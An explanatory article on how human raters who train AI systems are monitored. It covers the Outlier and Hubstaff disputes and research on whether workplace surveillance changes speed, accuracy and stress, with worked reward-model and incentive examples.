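# What electronic surveillance of workers teaches about monitoring human raters of AI

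## What do AI raters do, and how is their work watched?

Companies that build AI systems pay large numbers of people, called raters, to label data, compare answers and catch mistakes. Employers also call them annotators, contributors or tutors. Many raters work at home for platforms that assign tasks online. Software often times each task, takes screenshots or logs typing, and some platforms mix hidden test questions into the ordinary work.

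Nobody at the company sees the rater read, and a judgment that took ten seconds looks the same as one that took ten minutes. Psychologists and economists have studied monitored workers for decades, but few of their experiments involved people who rate AI output. Direct evidence about raters comes largely from company policies, interviews, lawsuits and complaints to regulators. These sources show fairly well what companies record, but much less about how the recording affects the ratings.

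### The work

Labelling is the oldest form of the job. A rater draws a box around each pedestrian in a street photograph, or marks a comment as abusive or harmless. In a preference comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Some projects replace that overall verdict with a list of written requirements, such as "gives the storage time in days", and the rater marks whether the answer meets each one. Raters also check AI output before anyone uses it, for instance by correcting a machine translation meant for a customer.

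*Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, uses the wider term data work, which also includes transcription and content moderation. It finds that the workforce is concentrated in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The sociologist Antonio Casilli similarly found, according to the news agency AFP, that most data labellers are between 18 and 30, live in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education. A better-paid tier has also developed. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier and DataAnnotation that recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists, at rates that reach $150 an hour or more. Raters in either tier may know little about the purpose of a task, and Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that workers often do not learn whom they are labelling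 data for.

### From a comparison to a reward model

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a prompt about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is fluent and friendly and gives two weeks. Answer B gives a few days and adds that the rice should cool quickly first. The rater picks B, and the company stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer as one record.

Engineers use many thousands of such records to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. The usual method borrows a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the two scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is

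1 / (1 + e^(r_A − r_B)).

Early in training, the reward model might give A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.7. The formula then puts the chance that the rater prefers B at about 38%, although the rater chose B. Training measures the error as the negative logarithm of that chance, here 0.97, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that B's score rises relative to A's. If the scores move to 0.6 for A and 1.4 for B, the predicted chance rises to 69% and the error falls to 0.37.

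After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. Engineers then use it to train the chatbot. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The stored record does not show whether the rater knew anything about food safety, looked the matter up or guessed. A rater who skimmed both answers and chose A for its pleasant tone would have left the same kind of record, and training would normally give it the same weight. The quality of a rater's attention therefore matters a great deal, so employers look for some outside sign of it.

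### How far models have taken over

Models now do part of the judging. In 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which a model replaces people in comparing pairs of answers for harmful content, using written principles. Software can also test answers that have a checkable form, such as a number or a working program, without a rater. AI developers seldom publish the proportion of ratings that still come from people, so the evidence on how far this has gone by late 2026 is indirect and mostly concerns hiring.

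That evidence suggests that the work is changing more than disappearing. Miller reported in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (2026) that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed at least 500 generalist tutors and annotators to move towards specialists, then paused hiring specialists too. Miller links the pause to regulatory scrutiny and market conditions, so it is weak evidence that models had taken over the specialists' tasks. AFP found demand rising for some skills, because judging chatbots' answers in mathematics, chemistry or less common languages takes more specialised knowledge as the chatbots improve. Even so, 36% of US data workers surveyed by the union CWA believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

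If machines take over the easy judgments first, a growing share of the judgments left to people will be hard. These are also the hardest for a platform to check, since it may have nobody on hand who knows the right answer.

### Four features that separate one kind of monitoring from another

Electronic performance monitoring means using technology to observe, record and analyse how a person works. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) draws on a report about California workplaces to list tools ranging from GPS trackers, cameras and wearable devices to software that collects fingerprints, eye movements and voice characteristics. A hidden test question and a keystroke logger both count as electronic monitoring but have almost nothing else in common, so the term is too broad to be much use for asking whether monitoring "works". Monitoring designs differ mainly in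 four features.

An employer may record a rater's activity (signs of being busy, such as keystrokes, mouse movement and screenshots), time, results, or reasons for a judgment. The distinction matters more for raters than for workers such as typists, because so much of rating is reading. A rater who spends eight minutes comparing two long answers may press no key until the end, so their activity log would look much like that of a rater who had left the room.

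How often work is monitored also varies. Some software records every few seconds, some takes a picture each minute, and a human reviewer may see only one finished task in twenty.

Workers can be only partly aware of how they are monitored. A rater can know that a platform tests its workers without knowing which tasks are tests, and hidden tests depend on that combination. A rater can also have accepted a privacy policy that mentions tracking without knowing that a particular tool is running.

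After a bad score, a platform may send the rater feedback, cut the pay for the task, offer fewer tasks or close the account. Two platforms with identical software could respond very differently.

The table applies the four features to designs that raters commonly meet. Its entries describe typical arrangements, and individual projects depart from them.

| Design | What the employer records | How continuously | What the rater knows | What may follow from a bad score |
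|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity tracking | Keystrokes, mouse movement, screenshots | Every few seconds to every few minutes | Usually that it runs, less often what it captures | Questions about hours, lost pay, suspension |
| Task timer | Minutes per task | On every task | The limit, and often a visible clock | Lower pay for the extra time |
| Golden question | The rater's answer against a known answer | On scattered tasks | That tests exist, but not which tasks they are | Removal from the project |
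| Audit | Finished work against a second person's judgment | On a sample of tasks | The outcome, if the platform shares it | Feedback, rework, removal |
| Written justification | The rater's reasons | On every task or a sample | Everything, since the rater writes it | A request to redo the task |

No public survey gives reliable monitoring rates for AI raters alone. The nearest figures cover European online platform workers of all kinds. In *Algorithmic control*, Eurofound found that 53% of respondents had their work captured by screenshots or keystroke logging, and that platforms monitored the messages and other communications of 67%. Rates differed greatly by age but very little by education. Among workers aged 18 to 34, 57% reported screen monitoring, compared with 38% of those aged 50 to 65. Eurofound suggests that older workers may choose platforms that manage them less closely. If so,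 the gap reflects which platforms each age group uses rather than leniency towards older workers.

Meridial, a work platform, states in its *Privacy Policy* that it collects mouse and keyboard activity levels and active session time "to validate billable work". It may also record the worker's full screen during a task, including every visible application. The policy lists quality assurance, compliance and fraud prevention as uses for those recordings. One piece of software could therefore check a worker's hours, honesty and quality of work, and the worker might have no easy way to tell which of the three had caused a problem.

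### The complaints against Outlier

The fullest public account of how a platform watches its raters comes from a dispute over Outlier, which the US company Scale AI runs. On 27 October 2026 the Vienna privacy organisation noyb announced, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, that it had filed five complaints against Scale AI. According to noyb, Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, and Scale AI's customers include Meta, OpenAI, Google and the US government.

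The complaints rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and each concerns one Outlier worker. According to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026), noyb sent two to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators of France, Italy and the Netherlands. It had to file country by country because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single authority takes the lead. All five complaints object to tracking tools on workers' devices, repeated biometric identity checks by the verification company Persona, and unanswered requests for personal data.

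One Dutch worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to services including Fullstory, LinkedIn, Segment and Google, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). In the French complaint, noyb alleges that Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input and sent network requests every few seconds.

DiPLab, a research group on platform labour, and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyses software on behalf of workers, did much of the technical work. They published a joint report, *Surveillance at scale*, on 15 October 2026. It drew on 35 interviews and identified 16 tracking tools, according to Carrer's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026); the complaints refer to as many as 19. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports in *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) that DiPLab also found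 that someone could turn the recorded data into a video of an entire work session.

*No boundaries*, by Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan, describes how session replay works on ordinary websites. A script records keystrokes, mouse movements, scrolling and the contents of the pages the visitor sees. Software can later play those events back over a copy of the page, without a camera or video file. Website owners commonly buy such services to find out where visitors get stuck, so a session-replay script on Outlier does not by itself show that managers use it to watch raters.

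A crucial question, still in dispute, is whether the data affects anyone's work. According to Carrer's summary of the DiPLab report, an automated system assigns tasks using performance and behavioural data that the platform collects during the work, without valid consent. If that is right, the tracking is part of how raters are managed. If the replay tools are used only to repair the website, noyb may still have a strong privacy case, but the case would be much weaker evidence of how Outlier judges performance. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, points out that the 900,000 figure describes the size of the platform and does not establish how many people the trackers followed.

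noyb has also asked regulators to examine how Outlier hands out tasks. The sociologist Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for two years at DiPLab, told Reuters that workers who finished 200 tasks within 24 hours could earn an extra $100 to $200, as Bot Mutiny reports. That allows seven minutes and twelve seconds per task for someone who neither sleeps nor eats. Workers also described short time limits with lower pay for overruns, and no pay for hours spent waiting for a task to appear.

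On 28 October, Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its data practices and requires contributors' consent, according to EconoTimes. It said it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential project information and pay people accurately. A spokesperson distinguished the disputed trackers from a separate tool, used on some projects, that records time and screen activity and that contributors switch on themselves. The company also said it does not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

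Popular AI describes the unusually exact terms in Scale AI's 19 August 2026 notice about that separate tool. The tool captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other tabs, private notifications and information about third parties. Scale AI deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it can keep video for 90 days. The tool does not record from the webcam or microphone, and it captures no keystrokes beyond what appears on the screen. An automated detection can lead to withheld pay or suspension, in severe cases after a single capture.

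In terms of the four features, the screen tool tracks activity nearly all the time, with the rater's knowledge and with serious consequences. The alleged web trackers record more often, and workers may have known far less about them. It would be wrong to assume that the limits in the notice apply to the trackers, or that an accusation about the trackers also describes the screen tool.

Scale AI's public defence, given to Reuters, is that contributors consent, but the notice relies on a different legal ground for screen monitoring, the company's "legitimate interests". Both accounts can be true, because a worker can click to agree without the company treating that click as its legal basis for the recording. Contributors may refuse the tool and stay on Outlier, but they cannot then start a paid session on a project that requires it. Regulators have to decide how free an agreement is when pay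 depends on it. None had ruled by early November 2026, so the complaints remain allegations.

### Hubstaff at xAI and Scale AI

An earlier dispute concerned software that was clearly for tracking workers rather than website analytics. In July 2025 xAI told the tutors who train its chatbot Grok to install Hubstaff, a commercial program for tracking working time. People Matters describes the dispute in *Elon Musk xAI pushes staff to install surveillance software on personal laptops*, drawing on documents and messages that Business Insider reviewed. Tutors without a company computer had until 11 July to install the program on their own laptops, and they had to allow screen captures.

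Hubstaff can log websites, applications, mouse movement and keystrokes. The Daily Beast reports in *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company's Employees Under Surveillance* that xAI promised to use it only to monitor web addresses and applications during working hours, and to take screenshots. Monitoring programs can often record more than an employer has switched on, and workers usually have to take the employer's word for what is being recorded.

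xAI's human resources department wrote that the software would streamline work and give "clearer insights into daily tutoring activities". According to People Matters, the company planned to use it to evaluate performance as well as to log hours. It already had a system of its own, Starfleet, that tracked the length of tasks and actions within the application. Hubstaff thus added a view of the rest of the computer to a record of the work that xAI largely had.

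Staff objected on the company's internal message channels. One tutor, who reportedly resigned over the order, called the software "surveillance disguised as productivity", and dozens of colleagues reacted in support. After Business Insider asked about the policy, xAI let tutors who were waiting for a company laptop delay installing Hubstaff until it arrived. The company also suggested using a separate user profile for work, or buying a new computer with a $50 monthly technology allowance. It kept the monitoring itself in place. It was unclear whether the changes applied to tutors who had already complied with the first order or bought their own machines.

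Scale AI had required Hubstaff on personal devices too, and a spokesperson defended it as a way to support "accurate payment submissions". *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, by the law firm King & Siegel, describes a California lawsuit over employment status. The plaintiff alleged that Scale AI's software took periodic screenshots and that the company docked pay when a task ran past its time estimate. The plaintiff argued that such close monitoring and direction showed control, so the company could not call its workers independent contractors. Scale AI settled for $12.5 million, which left the allegations unproven.

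### The companies' reasons

The companies have good reasons to monitor raters. An employer who pays remote workers by the hour needs some way to work out what it owes them, and a time log can also protect an honest rater whose hours the company disputes. Raters on some projects see unreleased models or a client's private material, which a single photograph of the screen could expose. The employment lawyer David Lowe told Business Insider that xAI could cite the protection of trade secrets in defence of Hubstaff. The Daily Beast quotes Lowe as adding that the next question is whether a less intrusive method would do the same job.

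Account sharing is the concern with the best independent support. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in European accounts for AI training work. One advertisement offered task-ready accounts and proxies, which disguise a user's location, and showed a dashboard associated with an Outlier account. If a physicist passes a platform's test and someone else buys the login and submits ratings, the platform has lost control of its data, whatever its other checks. An identity check at sign-up cannot catch a later sale, which is an argument for repeating the check. The workers in the noyb complaints object that the repeated checks were invasive and came without explanation. Popular AI reports that Outlier's privacy policy of March 2026 lets Scale AI keep verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction.

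These reasons justify some records much better than others. Billing requires start and stop times, preventing account sharing requires proof of identity, and protecting confidentiality requires some control over what leaves the screen. It is hard to see why any of these would require a connection to LinkedIn or TikTok while a rater works, and Outlier's policy gives marketing as the purpose for sharing data with social media and advertising networks. The workers seem to me to have the stronger case on this point, even if regulators later accept the screen tool and the identity checks.

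In public, the companies explain their monitoring mostly in terms of hours, identity and secrecy. They say little about careful judgment, though Meridial mentions quality assurance and xAI spoke of evaluating performance. A company could verify raters' hours and identities, keep its work secret, and still receive poor ratings. In the rice example, screenshots taken every minute would confirm that the right person had both answers open during paid time, but they wouldn't show whether that person noticed that two weeks is too long.

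## Does monitoring make people faster or more accurate?

People may try harder when they know someone is checking, so taking screenshots might lead raters to read more carefully, even though a screenshot cannot show whether they did. Economists express this idea in the principal–agent model, in which an employer cannot directly see a worker's effort, so the worker can slack without losing pay. Monitoring makes slacking riskier, so the model predicts that monitored people will perform better. The economist Bruno Frey objected in 1993 that workers may take monitoring as a sign of mistrust and put in less effort.

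Across nearly four decades of studies, monitored workers have on average been about as fast and as accurate as unmonitored ones, and somewhat more stressed. But the effects vary a good deal from job to job, and some experiments found large gains. Much of this research took place in call centres or used students in laboratories, so its lessons for raters have to be inferred from other kinds of work. One experiment is much closer to rating, because its 693 participants were online workers labelling pictures.

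### Two large meta-analyses

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into a single estimate. It covers 63 studies containing 70 separate samples of people and 233 measured effects. Some of the studies were experiments in which only one group was monitored. Others compared workplaces with and without monitoring, or surveyed workers about how closely their employer monitored them.

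Siegel and colleagues converted every result to a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is zero when two things are unrelated. Before they began, they had registered a prediction that monitoring would raise performance. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs only from −0.06 to 0.03. Monitoring had small correlations with stress (0.11), job satisfaction (−0.10) and counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting the employer's resources (0.09). These three are statistically distinguishable from zero.

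The other large review has two versions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people and found a small positive correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and task performance, meaning how well people do the core duties of their job. The team's enlarged 2022 version, which covered 94 samples and 23,461 workers, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance and again found more stress. The 2020 correlation is therefore a poor reason to expect monitoring to improve performance, but that version is still useful for its detailed comparison of different kinds of monitoring.

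Older reviews were more favourable. Carroll (2006) found that monitoring was positively related to performance, but looked only at monitoring as a way of giving feedback. Backhaus (2018), in *Context sensitive assistance and the effect of electronic monitoring at work*, reviewed 85 studies. Siegel and colleagues cite that review as having found a positive effect on performance, and they based their own prediction partly on it. But Backhaus's summary calls the performance findings "heterogeneous" and reports mostly small adverse effects on stress, satisfaction and workers' sense of control, so Backhaus disagrees with the later reviews less than that citation implies. Backhaus's longer report, *Review on effects of electronic surveillance at the workplace* (2018), suggests that the findings are mixed because monitoring can help through feedback and appreciation but do harm through control and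 coercion.

### What a correlation near zero can hide

If half of a group of workers were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress would mean that about 54 in every 100 monitored workers were more stressed than the typical worker in the whole group, compared with 46 in every 100 unmonitored workers. For performance, a correlation of −0.01 would mean that almost exactly 50 in every 100 workers, monitored or not, performed better than the typical worker. Siegel and colleagues argue that even the small effect on stress matters, because many people are monitored for hours a day over many years.

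The size of the stress effect is less certain than its direction. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.16 in field studies and 0.00 in laboratory studies. They suggest that laboratory studies understate the effect because students who do badly in an experiment seldom lose pay. But most of the field studies did not assign monitoring at random. Repetitive work is the easiest to monitor and can itself be stressful, so some of the 0.16 correlation may come from the jobs rather than the monitoring.

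The word "performance" covers both speed and accuracy. The studies that Siegel and colleagues combined used measures such as how fast people worked, how many corrected entries they made, or ratings of call-centre agents. If a study used several of these measures, the average included them all. Suppose a rater makes 50 judgments an hour and gets 45 right. Under monitoring, the same rater makes 60 and again gets 45 right. Speed has risen by a fifth, but accuracy has fallen from 90% to 75% and the number of wrong judgments has tripled. An average of speed and accuracy could show no change.

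Siegel and colleagues scored quantity and quality of work separately. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with quantity across 25 samples and −0.01 with quality across 15 samples. Monitoring is therefore unlikely to make people much faster but much less accurate in general. It could still speed people up in some jobs and slow them down in others.

The studies differ by more than chance would explain. Siegel and colleagues estimated how much the true effect on performance varies between studies, and their estimate implies that most true effects lie between about −0.2 and 0.2. At the top of that range, about 58 in 100 monitored workers would perform better than the typical worker, compared with 42 in 100 unmonitored ones. At the bottom, those figures would be reversed. Monitoring could therefore improve or worsen performance in a particular workplace, even if it has no effect on average.

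### Which kinds of monitoring do better?

Both teams looked for features of monitoring that might explain this spread. The table gives the main comparisons. Where a cell has two numbers, they follow the order in the first column. The last two rows have one number each because those studies directly compared more of a feature with less of it.

| Comparison | Source | Correlation with performance | Correlation with stress or attitudes |
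|---|---|---|---|
| Performance target / no target | Siegel and colleagues | −0.01 / −0.02 | Job satisfaction: −0.25 / −0.08 |
| Feedback / no feedback | Siegel and colleagues | 0.05 / −0.02 | Stress: 0.27 / −0.02 |
| Field / laboratory | Siegel and colleagues | 0.04 / −0.03 | Stress: 0.16 / 0.00 |
| Performance given as the purpose / no purpose given | Siegel and colleagues | −0.04 / 0.03 | Job satisfaction: −0.09 / −0.17 |
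| Performance given as the purpose / no purpose given | Ravid and colleagues | 0.08 / −0.05 | Attitudes to work: −0.20 / −0.27 |
| Monitoring the person / monitoring the task | Ravid and colleagues | 0.19 / 0.01 | Stress: 0.22 / 0.17 |
| Continuous / periodic recording | Ravid and colleagues | 0.02 / 0.17 | Attitudes to work: −0.22 / 0.00 |
| More invasive than the alternative | Ravid and colleagues | −0.22 | Attitudes to work: −0.17 |
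| More transparent than the alternative | Ravid and colleagues | 0.10 | Attitudes to work: 0.24 |

Very few of the performance figures are firm, and none of those from Siegel and colleagues is distinguishable from zero. The clearest warning is the −0.22 for invasive monitoring, but it comes from only six samples and its confidence interval almost reaches zero. Ravid and colleagues call monitoring invasive when it records more kinds of information, singles out individuals or gives workers less say over it. The evidence linking transparency to workers' attitudes is much stronger than the evidence linking it to their output.

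Monitoring was linked to more stress in the samples where people received feedback, which most managers think of as the helpful part of monitoring, but the feedback may not be the cause. Three of the four samples with feedback came from real workplaces, and all eleven without it came from laboratories, so the comparison is largely between field and laboratory studies.

The two teams' findings differ on whether stating the purpose of monitoring improves performance. Ravid and colleagues found slightly better task performance when employers gave a reason connected with performance, and a larger gain, about 0.2, when the reason was safety or record-keeping. They found no gain when employers gave no reason. In the data from Siegel and colleagues, the differences were small and in the opposite direction. It is plausible that giving a reason helps, but these averages do not establish it.

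Monitoring the person, for example with cameras or location tracking, was associated with better performance than monitoring the task, for example by counting typing speed. The confidence intervals overlapped, however. The direction of the difference is also surprising, because typing speed is closer to the work. These comparisons are between whole jobs, which may have differed in other ways.

The biggest gap in the research concerns the consequences workers face. Siegel and colleagues point out that researchers do not know how monitoring interacts with performance pay, dismissals or pay cuts. Many laboratory studies have no such consequences. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded as many paper aeroplanes as they could. These conditions are very different from working for a platform that suspends a rater over one screenshot.

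### Experiments in which monitoring helped

The clearest success comes from village schools in Rajasthan, India. Each school had one teacher and closed when that teacher was absent, which happened on 44% of days before the experiment. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) studied a remedy that the charity Seva Mandir introduced in 57 randomly chosen schools. A student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, using a camera with a tamper-proof clock. The day counted if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

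Pay depended on the pictures. A teacher with a camera received 500 rupees for up to ten days' attendance in a month and 50 rupees for every day beyond that. A teacher who attended for 20 days therefore earned 1,000 rupees, the flat monthly wage in 56 comparison schools. Over the next 30 months, inspectors who arrived unannounced found 21% of the teachers with cameras absent, compared with 42% of comparison teachers. According to J-PAL's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India*, 36% of the teachers with cameras attended at least 90% of school days, and only one comparison teacher did. After a year, children in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests.

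The cameras and the new pay rule arrived together, so comparing the two groups of schools cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues separated them by comparing attendance at the end of one month with attendance at the start of the next. Near the end of a month, a teacher who has missed most of it can no longer reach the eleventh day, so coming in tomorrow earns nothing extra. On the first of the next month, each day counts towards a bonus again. The camera works the same way on both days, so a change in attendance at the turn of the month reflects the money. The economists used patterns like this to build a model of how teachers respond to pay. When they set the bonus to zero, the model closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools. They concluded that the money alone could explain the gain, which leaves little to attribute to the feeling of being watched.

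The photographs recorded only whether teachers were present, yet the children also learned more. Duflo and colleagues found that teachers with cameras were just as likely as the others to be teaching when an inspector walked in. They argue that paying for attendance works when the main difficulty for the teacher is getting to school and teaching takes little extra effort from there. Online rating is nearly the opposite, because a rater at home can open a task at once, and the effort lies in reading two long answers and checking what they assert. A platform that pays raters for verified presence is therefore paying for the part that takes little effort.

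Airline captains are a better test of skilled work. In an eight-month field experiment, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, in *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, tested monitoring, feedback, targets and rewards that benefited a good cause. Monitoring and targets in particular made captains significantly more productive on the airline's chosen fuel-saving measures. Gosnell and colleagues also found that the practices improved job satisfaction, and captains overwhelmingly wanted more involvement from management. The near-zero average of Siegel and colleagues includes this experiment, which shows that such an average can include studies that found significant gains.

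Monitoring can evidently help people who do difficult work, such as flying an airliner. But an airline can directly measure fuel use, which it wants to reduce. A company that collects preference comparisons usually has no such measure of whether a judgment is good.

In a smaller experiment, *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2016) measured accuracy directly. They hired students to identify euro coins, then monitored and penalised their mistakes. The quality of the work improved only when the penalties were harsh, while punctuality, which was not monitored, got worse even when they were mild. As with the Indian teachers, the consequences attached to monitoring seem to have mattered more than the monitoring itself.

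### A new rule for people labelling pictures

Siegel and colleagues did not test whether task difficulty changes the effect, and Ravid and colleagues left job complexity for later research. Herz and Zihlmann (2024) tested difficulty directly in *Adverse effects of control?*, on people doing a rater's job. They hired 693 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

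Each worker received a dollar to review 20 pictures from lacrosse matches. For each picture, the worker had to say whether it was readable and, if so, enter five pieces of information about it. Some pictures needed a much longer look than others. Workers were paid automatically, regardless of the quality of their work, so they could have marked all 20 pictures unreadable and still received the dollar.

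The workers then did a second set of 20. Half continued under the same terms. The other half learned that a computer would count the pictures they marked as unreadable, and that anyone who marked more than eight would receive nothing. Only two pictures in each set were truly unreadable, so honest workers could easily stay within the limit, and dishonest workers could get around it by calling a picture readable and typing in anything. Herz and Zihlmann deliberately chose a rule too weak to discipline anyone so that they could see whether control itself does harm.

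The rule reduced the number of pictures workers filled in correctly by 5.5%. They wrongly skipped fewer pictures, as intended, so a manager who looked only at the number of skipped pictures would have thought the rule a success. But the number of pictures they filled in with a mistake rose by 16.8%.

The rule made no significant difference on the easiest third of the pictures, but it cut correct work by 8.3% on the middle third and by 20.5% on the hardest third. Uncontrolled workers got only about one and a quarter of the six hardest pictures right, so the 20.5% fall amounts to roughly a quarter of a picture per worker. The absolute loss on the middle third was about the same. The proportion is still the relevant figure for anyone who depends on the difficult items.

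Herz and Zihlmann also found that the rule reduced output most among people who had been working hard without it. They split the workers by how long they had spent on the first set. Output fell by 8.7% in the slower, apparently more motivated half and did not fall significantly in the other half. Time is an imperfect measure of motivation, since some people are just slow, but two other measures gave weaker evidence of the same pattern. Output fell by 9.6% among workers who had reread the instructions and by 4.2% among those who had not. It fell by 8.9% among lacrosse players and fans and by 4.7% among everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance.

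The experiment is the best evidence here for raters, but it has clear limits. Each set took about seven minutes, and the rule took effect halfway through the job, so workers may have taken it as a sign of distrust. Herz and Zihlmann caution that people who start a job with controls already in place may react differently. They also expect moderately effective controls to raise performance overall, at least where an employer can make up for poor work on one task with good work on another. The result is therefore stronger evidence against weak proxies for effort, such as a cap on skipped items, than against checking whether the answers are right.

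### Is judging an AI answer an easy task or a hard one?

Psychologists had reason to expect this divide between easy and hard tasks long before monitoring software existed. In what they call social facilitation, an audience tends to improve performance on simple or practised tasks and worsen it on difficult ones. Robert Zajonc proposed in 1965 that the presence of other people raises arousal, which strengthens whatever response comes most readily. That response is usually right in a familiar task but often wrong in a difficult one, where the person has to hold it back long enough to think.

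John Aiello and Kathryn Kolb applied the idea to electronic monitoring in a 1995 experiment with students entering data. Highly skilled students made more entries when software monitored them than similar students did without monitoring, while less skilled students made fewer. Everyone had the same task, so the effect depended on how difficult it was for each person. Siegel and colleagues list the experiment among studies that found no gain in performance, as one would expect if the opposite effects partly cancel.

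Social facilitation does not fully explain the lacrosse results, however, because arousal alone gives no obvious reason for the most motivated workers to lose the most. Distrust fits that result better. So does a simpler explanation that Herz and Zihlmann also give, which is that people who decide to save effort will save it on the difficult pictures, which take the most effort. More practice should help if the problem is arousal, but it will not do much if the problem is distrust.

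Some rating work is simple. A rater who has drawn boxes around pedestrians for a month rarely has to think about where the edges go. Checking whether an answer "gives the storage time in days" is not much harder. For tasks like these, the theory predicts that monitoring will do little harm and may speed people up.

Preference comparisons are only partly routine. A rater may have done thousands and know the screen by heart, but each new prompt can raise a question the rater has never considered. In the cooked-rice example, the wrong answer is more appealing at first, and a careful rater has to resist it and look up the storage time. If social facilitation works here as it does in data entry, monitoring would make the wrong answer harder to resist. This is an inference from other tasks, but it concerns the hard judgments that companies still need people to make.

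A platform could easily miss such damage. Suppose raters correctly judge 76 of 80 easy comparisons and 10 of 20 hard ones. If a new control did not affect the easy ones but cut correct work on the hard ones by a fifth, as the rule did for the lacrosse pictures, the total would fall only from 86 to 84. A manager might mistake that for normal weekly variation, but raters would get only 8 of the 20 hard comparisons right, which is worse than chance.

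## What happens to the parts of the job that are not measured?

A manager who counts only finished comparisons would miss that damage, because a careless comparison adds as much to the count as a careful one. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom extended the principal–agent model to jobs like this, where an employer can measure some parts of the job but not others. In the basic model, a worker decides only how hard to work, so rewarding results brings more effort. In their multitask version, the worker also decides how to divide that effort among tasks, and a reward for one part of the job can draw effort away from the rest.

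Raters describe this happening under task timers and activity scores, but their accounts come mostly from interviews, a union survey and personal essays. The relevant experiments involve students sorting coins and online workers labelling pictures, documents and videos.

### Paying for speed when care is invisible

Suppose a rater divides effort between speed, s, and care, c. The platform pays b for each unit of speed. It cannot observe care, so it pays nothing for it, but the rater takes some pride in good work, worth m per unit of care. In a simple version of the model, the rater chooses s and c to make this total as large as possible:

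b·s + m·c − ½(s² + c²) − k·s·c

The first two terms are what the rater gains. The third is the strain of effort, which increases faster the harder the rater works. The last term makes each kind of effort more tiring for someone already busy with the other, and k sets the size of this effect.

Let m be 1 and k be 0.5. When the platform pays 1 for speed, the rater's best choice is 0.67 units of each kind of effort. If the payment rises to 1.5, speed doubles to 1.33 and care halves to 0.33. At a payment of 2, care falls to zero. A manager who measured only speed would see only improvement. The rater works harder in total and takes as much pride in good work as before, but now gives up more speed pay for each unit of care.

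The outcome depends on k. If k is zero, care stays at 1 however much the platform pays for speed. This is roughly what happened with the Rajasthan teachers, who were paid more for attending and taught no less once they arrived. For raters k is probably large, because a rater who reads the second answer to the end, or looks up how long cooked rice keeps, could have spent that time on the next task.

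Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cannot measure an important part of a job may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward the part that is easy to measure. They assume that people will do a reasonable amount of careful work without a reward, so a flat wage would get very little out of a rater who took no pride in the work.

### The coin experiment

In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, the experiment in which only harsh penalties improved students' work, Belot and Schröder tracked three parts of a job but monitored only one. They gave each of 91 students four boxes holding a total of 780 euro coins, worth €114.70. The students took the coins home, recorded each coin's value and country of origin, and brought everything back the next day at a time they had chosen. A student could do the job badly by making mistakes, returning late or keeping some of the coins.

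One group received €20, and no one checked their work. Students in the other two groups knew that someone would check one of their four boxes and cut their pay if it contained too many mistakes.

| | No monitoring | Mild penalty | Harsh penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes allowed in the checked box | No check | 10 | 2 |
| Pay after too many mistakes | €20 | €19 | €5 |
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
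| Students with ten or more mistakes | 23% | 30% | 16% |
| Average delay in returning the coins | 0.8 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| Average working time, as students reported it | 112 minutes | 113 minutes | 124 minutes |
| Students who stole coins | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 31 |

The mild penalty did not change the quality of the work. Students facing the harsh penalty made a third fewer mistakes on average. Belot and Schröder's 2013 working paper reports a 40% fall, apparently by treating a regression coefficient of −0.407 as a percentage change, but that coefficient converts to a 33% fall. The average fell because fewer students were very sloppy. The share who made two mistakes or fewer hardly changed: it was 35% under the harsh penalty and 37% without monitoring.

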